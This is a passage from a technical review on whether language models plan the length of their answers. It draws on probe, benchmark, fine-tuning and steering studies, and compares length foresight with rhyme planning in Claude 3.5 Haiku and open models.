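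The comparison somewhat favors the probe. The researchers asked each model to estimate the length of the answer it was about to give, but they scored the estimate against an answer from an earlier run, whose prompt didn't include that request. Adding the request can change the answer. If the answer lengths with and without the request had a correlation of 0.7, a model that perfectly predicted the length of its new answer would score only 0.7. The probe doesn't have this problem, because it uses the state from which the scored answer began.

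Still, this can't explain a correlation near zero. Both answers respond to the same question, so their lengths should be clearly related.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, had already measured how much the error depends on which answer the estimate is compared with. They gave seven chatbots 175 instructions and asked them to estimate the length of each answer in words before writing it. They compared each estimate with the answer that followed it, and then with a separate answer to the same instruction without the request for an estimate. The table gives the average errors in words.

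| Model | Answer that follows | Separate answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 |
| Bard | 70 | 130 |
| HuggingChat-30B | 77 | 113 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 |

GPT-4's estimates look excellent in the first column and poor in the second. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the method, since a model can write its answer to fit an estimate that is already in the text. A model that picked the number 60 at random and then wrote 60 words would get a perfect score without having predicted anything. Asking for an estimate may also have made the answers shorter, which would reduce errors measured in words even if the number itself had no effect. The two Vicuna models' estimates seem to have had little effect on their answers, since their errors are about the same in both columns.

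The second column is therefore the better measure of foresight, and it corresponds to how Dong and colleagues scored their models.

### What happens when the model gets training too

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B to reply to an instruction with only the expected length of its answer. They used 10,000 instructions and treated the length of the longest of four sampled answers as correct. Fine-tuning cut the model's error from 193 to 63 and raised the share of estimates within 100 of the actual length from 59% to 81%. A probe, a small neural network trained on Vicuna's hidden states, had an error of 73, so the fine-tuned model's stated estimates were slightly better.

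This weakens Dong and colleagues' conclusion that models have plans they can't express. An untrained model has little experience of how long its answers are in tokens or words, so it could estimate their length badly even if the information in its hidden states were easy to use.

The fine-tuned model's success doesn't show that it consults a plan either. Fine-tuning may have taught it the typical length for each kind of question, as a text-only predictor would learn it. Zheng and colleagues also trained other models to predict Vicuna's lengths, including LLaMA-7B, the base model for Vicuna. When both were fine-tuned to predict length through a special token, Vicuna had an error of 84 and LLaMA-7B had an error of 81, so Vicuna had no advantage in predicting the length of its own answers.

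Probes on hidden states gave the opposite result, with an error of 73 for Vicuna's states and 127 for LLaMA's. But the probe on the much older GPT-2 had exactly the same error and two accuracy scores as the one on LLaMA. This suggests that both probes were predicting nearly the same length for every instruction. If so, we can infer little from the result about what LLaMA's hidden states contain.

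*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. The paper concludes that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of its own processing. If the same applies to length, a model can estimate length from the features that later make its answer long, even if it has no length plan.

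### Newer tests of self-estimates

More recent models are not clearly better at estimating their own response lengths without training. Wen and colleagues used such self-estimates as a baseline for their length predictor. On Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates were off by 285 tokens on average, compared with 103 for a small text encoder and 47 for a plain probe on Llama's hidden states.

Llama's estimates were less accurate than guessing zero every time, because the average answer had only 250 tokens. An estimate can be further off than zero only if it is more than twice the actual length, so some of Llama's estimates must have been that high. On ShareGPT, its average error was 283 tokens. Always guessing the median length would have been more accurate, since the average error of that guess can't exceed the standard deviation of the lengths, which was 277 tokens.

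Llama-3.2-1B has about an eighth as many parameters as the larger model, but it made smaller errors on all three datasets: 204 tokens on ShareGPT, 133 on Alpaca and 172 on LMSYS, where the larger model's error was 179. This differs from Zheng and colleagues' finding that larger models estimate better.

Wen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can think before it answers. Its errors were 656 to 936 tokens, almost as large as the average lengths, probably because its estimates covered only the final answer and left out the thinking. Coding agents have a similar problem on a larger scale. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents' predictions of the tokens they would need for a task correlated modestly with actual use but were systematically too low.

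### How far models miss a requested length

Meeting a requested length is easier in one respect, because the model has to track its progress and stop in time but doesn't have to predict anything. Tuned models usually manage this for targets of a few words, but accuracy falls sharply with longer targets.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on ten targets from 16 to 8,192 words. They combined each target with 360 English and Chinese tasks and asked for exactly, at most or at least that length, which makes 10,800 prompts. (For Chinese they counted characters.) Their basic measure is the length deviation, the relative difference between the actual length $L$ and the target $c$:

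$$LD = \frac{L - c}{c}$$

For exact targets, they convert this into a score that penalises short texts more than long ones:

$$LS = \begin{cases} 100\, e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD < 0 \\ 100\, e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

Twenty-three of the 26 models had an average score below 60. The score falls quickly as the error grows, and a text only 10% too short already gets 61, so the deviations are easier to interpret. Without a thinking phase, GPT-4o missed exact targets by 31% on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 30% and Llama-3.1-8B by 70%. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did best, with an average miss of 13%. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current ones do.

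No model consistently scored above 40 for targets of 4,096 words or more. Miscounting is only part of the problem, because at 8,192 words, more than 10% of outputs on average were refusals, premature endings or similar evasions.

Setting targets in tokens, the units in which models process text, does not obviously help them. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a token version of the benchmark, and GPT-4o deviated from the targets by 74% on average, though this result is not directly comparable with those from the other version. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict the remaining length at every token, and used its predictions to guide the choice of the next token. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact targets from 30.9 to 64.8.

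### Losing count

A model might miss a length target because it doesn't know how much it has written. Researchers can test this by asking it to count the length of a finished text, which doesn't require looking ahead.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B summarize government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked for its length. For all three models, the error grew with the length of the text. This alone is not surprising, since a constant 10% error would be 10 tokens at 100 and 40 at 400. More tellingly, counting and compliance went together. Llama was much better at estimating length in words than in tokens, and it was also better at meeting targets set in words.

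*LIFEBench* found a different kind of error when it told each model to end its text with a word count. In its examples, the reported counts erred towards the target. They were too low when models overshot a short target and too high when models fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written. A self-reported count can therefore look accurate only because the model met its target.

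Xiao and colleagues also tested whether giving the model a correct count would help. They interrupted it at the end of every sentence and inserted the length so far, measured by an external tool. The table gives the average errors for summaries without and with this feedback.

| Model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 / 34 | 33 / 16 | 2.9 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 / 23 | 61 / 21 | 3.8 / 0.57 |
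| Qwen3-4B | 58 / 61 | 71 / 32 | 15.9 / 1.4 |

Feedback reduced the average error in every case except token targets with Qwen3-4B. Even there, the share of texts within 10 tokens of the target rose from 12% to 21%, so a few very large misses probably raised the average.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation between counting and compliance, because the researchers changed the information available to the model. It suggests that models often miss the target because they lack a reliable count rather than because they ignore the target. But the inserted text also reminds the model of its target after every sentence. Inserting wrong counts would separate the effect of the count from the effect of the reminder. If the displayed count were always 20% too high and the model relied on it, its texts should come out about 17% too short.

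### Training a model to count and comply

*LARFT*, a training method from March 2026, tries to improve both skills together. Its first part is reinforcement learning with a reward for meeting the target:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

For every prompt, the model writes four answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the target is 200 words and the answers have 120, 180, 210 and 300 words, their rewards are 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5. Training then makes the 180-word and 210-word answers more likely and the other two less likely.

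The second part reuses the answers as counting exercises. The model is given its own text, told to count the words, and trained to produce the correct number. An answer that badly missed its target is as useful here as one that met it. The exercises' weight in the overall objective starts small and falls to zero by the end of training, so that the reward increasingly dominates.

The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models on 8,732 prompts with targets of 10 to 4,000 words. The table gives the average deviation on *LIFEBench*, excluding the benchmark's longest targets.

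| Model | Untrained | Reward alone | Reward and counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

Counting exercises by themselves hardly changed compliance. The length score rose from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and fell from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. When reinforcement learning followed the exercises, however, the models scored an average of 3.9 points higher than with the reward alone. Doing both at once added another 3 points. (These gains add up to about 7 points, whereas the main results imply an average lead of 9.5 on *LIFEBench*, so the two sets of figures don't seem to come from the same comparison.)

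The paper describes this as a gap between cognition and action, in which a model can learn to count without using the count when it writes. This is compatible with the feedback experiment, where Xiao and colleagues gave the model a count during writing, at points where it could act on it. The counting exercises, by contrast, only teach the model to measure a finished text on request.

Combining the reward with the counting exercises may help because it keeps the model's outputs varied, rather than because the model practices counting. With the reward alone, the outputs quickly lost variety during training and progress stalled. With the exercises, the outputs stayed more varied, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of outputs to learn from. Another exercise on the model's own text, such as naming its topic, might have the same effect. Replacing the counting exercises with one like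 this would show how much the counting contributes.

### The number in the prompt

To test whether training had taught the model to plan its answer's length, the researchers trained linear probes to predict that length from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at the first generated token. The predictions were poor in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 10 of 28. The correlation between predicted and actual length was highest for the model trained on both reward and counting, which the researchers interpret as a better ability to plan length.

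A simpler explanation is that the probes may be recovering the target length stated in the prompt. They used 100 prompts from *LIFEBench*, all of which state a target between 128 and 512 words. A probe that recovers just this number will predict the response length well only if the model follows the prompt. Better compliance therefore raises the correlation even if the model's internal representation of length stays the same.

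One can estimate how large this effect is. *LIFEBench* has only three targets in that range: 128, 256 and 512. Suppose each is equally common, and the actual length is $L = c(1 + e)$, where $e$ is a random relative error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The correlation between the stated target and the actual length is then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2\, \dfrac{E[c^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4.5\, s^2}}$$

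If the errors are roughly normal, $s$ is about 1.25 times the average deviation. For Qwen2.5-7B's deviations of 31.0%, 17.2% and 10.8%, this gives correlations of 0.77, 0.91 and 0.96. So a probe that only distinguished three numbers could make the untrained model look like a mediocre planner and the fully trained one an excellent planner. The calculation is rough, because the deviations come from a wider range of targets and because always being 20% short wouldn't lower a model's correlation. Real probes would also do worse than this ideal one, since each had only 80 prompts to learn from.

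The improvement around layer 10 doesn't help decide between the explanations because, as with Dong and colleagues' probes, even information merely copied from the prompt would be missing from the earliest layers.

It's also unclear whether the probe reads a state from before the answer. The paper places the probe at the position of the first generated token, but says the model has not yet generated any content. If the state was computed from that token, the model has already received one token of its response as input, and that token can carry information about the length. This problem is smaller than the one with the stated target, and researchers could avoid it by using the state at the end of the prompt.

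The existing data would allow a better test, in which the probe predicts how far each answer falls above or below its target instead of predicting the length itself. Reading the number in the prompt would then help little, unless the model tends to miss some targets in a particular direction. With only 100 prompts, though, a modest correlation would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the test would need more data. Another test would train and evaluate the probes on ordinary questions with no stated length. If *LARFT* had improved planning in general, its advantage should persist there.

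The same study also probed the last generated token and found the length readable as early as layer 2. This more likely reflects an estimate of the current position in the text than the stated target, since the probes at the first token found almost nothing before layer 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku forms a similar estimate, a character count, in its first two layers. A position estimate would not automatically help a model count its words when asked, because by then the text is part of a new prompt, and the model has to turn a position into a number of words and write it out.

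## How does foresight about length compare with planning particular words?

The evidence for planning is stronger for rhymes than for length. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyme word before it starts the line, and changing that representation changes both the last word and the words that lead up to it. Most open models fail a similar test, and outside poetry, probes can rarely predict exact words more than a few tokens ahead. Length can be predictable much further ahead because specifying a rough length takes much less information than specifying a sequence of words. Some of the information about length may be there only because it helps the model choose its first token.

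### How Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" only at the end of the line or earlier.

They examined the model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into features, most of which respond to a single concept. At the newline token after the first line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. They then suppressed these features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. When they did this at one token at a time, it affected the last word only if that token was the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line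 with the added word in 70% of cases.

The planned word also shaped the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a lead-up that suited "habit" instead. The result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the representation causes the model to write both the planned word and a lead-up that fits it.

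The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some, or the model does not always plan its rhymes. The model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment.

### Which open models pass a similar test?

Ma and Rui looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict, from the hidden state at the newline or a later token, which rhyme word the model would write.

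In the largest model of each family, the newline probe clearly outperformed the probe at the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Later tokens can attend back to the newline or to the first line, so they do not need their own copy of the rhyme. For length, by contrast, the hidden states during an answer usually contain information about the remaining length that the prompt-end state lacks.

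As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from the Pile. These probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guesses based on token frequency. In the couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the couplet probes predicted it much better. However, a probe could do this by detecting the last word of the first line and learning which words usually rhyme with it.

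To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at one token, in all layers, with those from a first line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then ended in the new rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
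| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the rhyme word stopped working and patching the newline started working. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the newline. Changing the rhyme information passing through these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's entire state in the best single layer.

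These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 continuations each. The test is also narrower than the one on Claude. It measures whether the rhyme changes, not whether the model writes towards a particular word, and the example prompts already contain the first three words of the second line.

The newline matters in Gemma-2-9B as well as in Gemma-3-27B. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, could steer the rhyme from the newline in Gemma-2-9B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which tends to be active at the end of the first line and at the newline after it. The feature is not active at the newline after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. The corresponding feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the newline. A 9-billion-parameter model therefore seems to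 have a mechanism that a 70-billion-parameter one lacks, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning in Qwen-3 models, although the larger ones completed more than half of their couplets with a correct rhyme. The models often identified the rhyme early but did not shape the rest of the line to lead to it. They were better at planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active in the 14-billion-parameter model and help it produce "an" rather than "a". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always produced "a".

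### When an intervention only changes the next word

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign that they plan a rhyme at the newline. The experiment also shows that an intervention can have a strong effect without altering a plan.

Jacopin added a feature for a new rhyme word at the newline, then let the model write the whole line. In one set-up with Gemma-2-2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" is the added word and "out" fits the original rhyme.

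Jacopin then swapped the newline's hidden states between poems that were identical except for the word that set the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The swapped states differed, so the newline contained some information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but does not refute it, because the models tested are much smaller than Claude.

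The same problem could affect experiments on length. The state at the end of the prompt directly produces the answer's first token. If researchers add a vector for "long answer" to this state and the model opens with "Here are" instead of "Yes", the answer will probably be longer. But the vector may have changed only the opening, which then led to a longer answer. To show that the model plans length, the researchers would have to keep the opening the same.

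### How far ahead can probes read ordinary text?

Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict each of the next eight tokens in the reasoning of two models. In the model they had trained on their own tasks, the probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Beyond those, accuracy generally fell with distance, though it held up better on tasks whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as checking digits one by one. Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, was less predictable on every task. These results apply to ordinary models only by analogy.

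*ParaScopes* looks for the general content of the next paragraph, rather than its exact words, in the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a paragraph break. It tries to turn these states into text in two ways. One method inserts them into a copy of the model that has no other context and lets it continue writing. The other uses a linear map to predict a summary vector of the upcoming paragraph, which a separate network converts into text.

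The claim that the states encode the equivalent of "5+ tokens" means that text decoded from them is about as similar to the real paragraph as what the model writes after seeing that paragraph's first five tokens. It doesn't mean that the next five tokens can be decoded. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the two decoding methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, while the model scored 0.50 after seeing five real tokens and 0.20 after seeing none.

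General content was much easier to recover than detail. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original. Inserting the states into a blank copy lowered the first figure to 43% and raised the second to 15%. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt, the subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, and 24% of the outlines shared at least minimal details.

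The topic of a new paragraph also became readable late. When Gemma-2-9B wrote texts on two unrelated topics, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The prompt had announced both topics, so the model could look up the second one when it needed it. If this is typical, a model is unlikely to estimate total length early on by adding up the lengths of paragraphs it has already planned.

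How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output contains about later tokens. This information was mostly about the next few tokens in strings that follow a formal grammar, but extended much further in a path-finding task.

### Why length can be predictable when the words are not

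Suppose a user asks a model to simulate 50 rolls of a die. The length of the answer is clear from the start because it depends only on how many numbers there are, but nobody can predict the eighth number with better than a one-in-six chance of being right.

In the Parity task, probes can also predict the length of the reasoning from the beginning, but they can predict the answer, odd or even, only much later. Xu and colleagues' probe assigned the correct answer a probability of about 0.51 until the model had counted the last digit, and 0.97 after that.

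Information theory makes it possible to compare length with words on one scale. If predicted and actual lengths follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the prediction provides

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r^2)$$

bits of information about the actual length. Dong and colleagues' probes reached correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 for tuned models, which corresponds to 0.8 to 0.9 bits. That is slightly less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. Real lengths aren't exactly normal, but the order of magnitude should be right. Identifying one of ten equally likely rhyme families takes 3.3 bits. If each token of a 200-token answer added only one bit, the full wording would take 200 bits.

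Predicted length can correlate highly with actual length even when predictions of particular words are poor. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt can contain enough information to separate short answers from long ones without containing the wording of either.

A plan for particular words could also determine length as a side effect. In the couplet, Claude ends the line once it has written "rabbit", so it can stop in the right place without storing the number of words. The same goes for a maths solution that ends once the model has stated the result.

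### Information for the next token or for later ones?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's hidden states contain information about later tokens. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes something now because later tokens will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the second, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of that is also useful later.

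Training can encourage both. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the model's parameters as used at position $i$. Since the model uses the same parameters everywhere, training adjusts them according to the sum

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at one position for reducing errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a procedure they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still use information from earlier tokens, but its training does not reward preparing that information for later use.

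They first checked that transformers can learn pre-caching at all. In an artificial task, each position received a random number $x$, and the model sometimes had to add up $\sin(10x)$ from the previous ten positions. The easiest solution is to compute each sine when its number arrives, although the sine has no immediate use. Normally trained models did this and had errors of at most 0.1, while myopic models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

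The difference was much smaller for natural language. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached an average loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the Pythia family, however, the gap grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues considered it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

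### What the two accounts predict for length

Under breadcrumbs, the prompt-end state contains information about length because it has to produce the first token, which can hint at the length of the answer. In the simplest version, the length estimate depends only on the probabilities of the possible first tokens:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_x p(x)\, m(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the answer starts with token $x$, and $m(x)$ is the average length of answers that do. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and leads to 40 tokens on average, and "There" has a probability of 0.2 and leads to 240, the estimate is 80 tokens. A predictor that received only these probabilities should be as accurate as a probe on the whole hidden state. The probe should also lose most of its accuracy among answers that begin with the same few words.

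Under pre-caching, the state would contain information about length that isn't needed to predict the first token, because the model uses it at later tokens to determine when to stop. The probe should then remain accurate when the opening is fixed. A model with myopic training should lack this extra information.

The length studies do not report these comparisons. Wu and colleagues' experiments also provide little evidence about length, because they used sequences of only 64 tokens, too short to hold most of the answers in the length studies. Average loss is also a poor way to detect a length estimate. If a stored estimate lowered the loss at the end-of-sequence token by 2, a large improvement, the average loss over a 200-token answer would fall by only 0.01.

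### Later tests of pre-caching

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found evidence for both accounts. They trained tiny models on children's stories and gave them 64-token excerpts from random places. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but the models still learned grammatical features such as parts of speech about as well as they did without it.

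Pre-caching did contribute to one feature closer to length, which was how far into the original story a token was. The model couldn't work this out by counting, because the excerpt left out the beginning. A model that recognises the middle or end of a story has some of the information it needs to estimate how much is left. This is the most relevant evidence for a pre-cached length estimate, although the models were tiny and the feature was position in the text rather than remaining length.

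Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B and measured how much this changed its predictions of the next token and of later ones. They also trained a linear predictor of tokens up to five positions further ahead. The predictor relied less on the features that mattered most for later predictions, which the researchers consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This may not hold for length, because a length estimate would have to work over hundreds of tokens. Wu and colleagues' Pythia results suggest that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. We can't use the Gemma result to check this, because Gemma-2-2B has 2.6 billion parameters and is no larger than their largest model.

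Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model may also compute it at others where it has no use. For example, recognising that an answer is almost complete helps a model near the end of the answer. The same parameters might produce a rough estimate of remaining length at the end of the prompt, even if the model doesn't use that estimate to predict the first token or any later one. A probe could read the estimate, but changing it would not affect when the answer ends.

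### What a length plan would have to show

To match the rhyme evidence, researchers would have to change a model's length estimate before the answer starts and see the answer end at a different point. The first few tokens would have to stay the same, because otherwise the opening alone could cause the effect. Raising the estimate by 100 tokens should also make the answer about 100 tokens longer, while random changes of the same size should not.

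Length is harder to isolate than rhyme. Replacing "fright" with "fear" changes the rhyme and leaves the rest of a poem almost untouched, but changing a question to make its answer longer usually changes the content too. Researchers could average the difference in activations between short-answer and long-answer prompts over many topics, then test the resulting vector on topics they had left out.

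An effect on length is also harder to detect. A line rarely ends in an unrelated rhyme by chance, so a rate of 67% is clearly an effect of the intervention, but lengths vary even without one. When Llama-3.1-8B answers the same school-level maths problem repeatedly, the spread in length is about 35 tokens, or a standard deviation of about 44 if lengths are roughly normal. Detecting an average change of 20 tokens on one problem with 80% probability would take about 75 answers with the intervention and 75 without.

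To fully match the result for Claude, the model would also have to adapt its content to the new length. With a lower estimate, it should make fewer points or explain them more briefly, and still reach a proper conclusion. The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct come closest to this standard, but they track a length that the prompt sets.

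## Does the model use the length estimate when it writes?

No published experiment seems to show that an ordinary model uses the length estimate that a probe finds at the end of the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers longer or shorter by adding a vector from one of their probes to its hidden states. But a vector can change length even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. In some models that summarise sentences, scaling a few numbers in an early layer also changes the summary's length, but these numbers probably track how much the model has already written. A better test would change only the estimate at the end of the prompt, keep the answer's first tokens the same, and check whether the answer ends at a different point.

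### Why the model might ignore the estimate

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and later layers don't use every pattern in them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested probes for four concepts, including sentiment and truthfulness, on Llama-3.2-1B. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score for every concept except truthfulness, but never changed the model's top token. That token changed every time when features that mattered only to the model's prediction were removed, and the probe's score hardly moved.

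How much a probe's reading changes also doesn't reliably predict how much the output will change. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that only their truth probe used, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model shifted the reading by only 5% but flipped far more of the model's answers. Likewise, an intervention could raise a probe's length estimate from 200 to 300 tokens without making the answer any longer.

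### Steering the length of maths answers

Merzouk and colleagues took their steering vector from the probe that predicts the remaining length at every token. That probe reads all layers at once, so its weights split into one vector $w_\ell$ per layer. While Llama-3.1-8B solved the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, they changed the hidden state in one layer at every position:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha \frac{w_\ell}{\lVert w_\ell \rVert}$$

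The strength $\alpha$ ranged from −12 to 12. If the direction works as intended, positive values lengthen the answer and negative values shorten it. Each cell gives the average length in tokens, then the share of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit.

| Strength | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 / 0% | 318 / 25.3% | 111 / 0% |
| −8 | 22 / 0% | 58 / 0.2% | 155 / 0% |
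| −4 | 145 / 0.6% | 166 / 0% | 213 / 0.2% |
| 0 | 232 / 0.5% | 230 / 0.5% | 227 / 0.5% |
| +4 | 202 / 0.8% | 798 / 67.1% | 240 / 0.7% |
| +8 | 862 / 82.5% | 1,023 / 99.9% | 283 / 2.1% |
| +12 | 1,024 / 100% | 1,024 / 100% | 741 / 58.0% |

At layer 24, answer length rises steadily with steering strength, from 155 tokens at −8 to 283 at +8. Some of the increase at +8 comes from answers that ran until they hit the length limit. About 1.6% more answers did so than without steering, and if these would otherwise have been of average length, they account for roughly 13 of the 56 extra tokens.

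The other two layers behave erratically. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortens the answers, while +8 makes most of them run to the limit. At layer 16, +4 already makes most answers run to the limit, and −12 gives much longer answers than −8.

To check fluency, the researchers measured how likely the steered text was under the unsteered model. Without steering, the average negative log-likelihood per token was 0.18, or a typical probability of $e^{-0.18} \approx 84\%$ per token. Steering at layer 24 raised the average to 0.31 (about 73%) at a strength of −8 and 0.26 (about 77%) at +8, so the steered text was still fairly likely under the unsteered model.

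However, this measure misses some serious failures. At layer 8 and a strength of +12, every answer ran to the limit, yet the score was 0.24, better than for the shortened answers at layer 24. The researchers also didn't measure how many problems the steered model solved, so it's unclear whether an answer that is a third shorter is more concise or leaves out a necessary step.

### What the steering result leaves open

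Merzouk and colleagues take their steering vector from a probe trained on partly written answers and add it at every token, so the experiment doesn't test the estimate at the end of the prompt. Their controls suggest that the probe is accurate mostly because it tracks progress, so the vector may mainly represent how close the answer is to its end. Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in couplets, normally active two to four tokens before a line break. Strengthening them made the rhyme appear more than two words early. A model can therefore respond to a signal that the end is near without having chosen the endpoint in advance.

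The vector could also directly change the score of the end-of-sequence token. Suppose an answer reaches a natural stopping point where the model has a 90% chance of stopping. Lowering the score by 2 reduces the odds of stopping from 9 to $9e^{-2} \approx 1.2$, so the probability falls to 55%. Almost half of such answers would then continue, even though the model's length estimate hasn't changed. A direct effect like this is a real possibility at layer 24 of 32, where the hidden state is already close to the output.

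There is no random-direction control either, so it's unclear whether the probe's direction is special. The researchers note that positive and negative strengths have opposite effects at layer 24, which would fit a specific effect on length. This is weak evidence, because for small changes almost any direction that affects length will do this. If $g$ describes how the stopping score responds to the hidden state, adding a vector $\alpha d$ changes that score by about

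$$\alpha\,(g \cdot d)$$

Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the effect whatever $d$ represents, so the only informative result is that positive strengths lengthen the answer. But a random direction with any effect on length would also do this half the time.

A random control can be informative even in a small experiment. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with derailed responses, which reduced their number from 21 to 9 out of 50. Removing a random direction instead reduced it only to 19. When the two halves of the data were swapped, there were 23 derailed responses with no intervention, 5 after removing the fitted direction and 23 after removing the random one.

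Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to 8 after seeing all the results. The effect there is far too large to be sampling noise, but choosing this way makes it harder to tell whether the vector has a clean effect because it represents length or because one of three layers happened not to be disrupted much by it.

### The difference between control and use

Successful steering doesn't imply that the model normally uses the direction. By the formula above, the direction's normal influence depends on how much hidden states vary along it. If they typically vary by 0.1 and researchers add 8, the intervention is 80 times the typical variation. It could have a big effect on length even if natural variation along the same direction has almost none. Merzouk and colleagues do not report how their steering strengths compare with this natural variation.

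Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the difference for other tasks. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate from English to Spanish. For each task, they compared prompts whose examples had correct answers with prompts whose examples had wrong ones. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt in the Qwen model, and 26 times as long in the Llama model. At these lengths, the vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the hidden states in all remaining layers. When they shortened the vectors to the length of that typical difference, the effect dropped to 0.7% and 1.7%.

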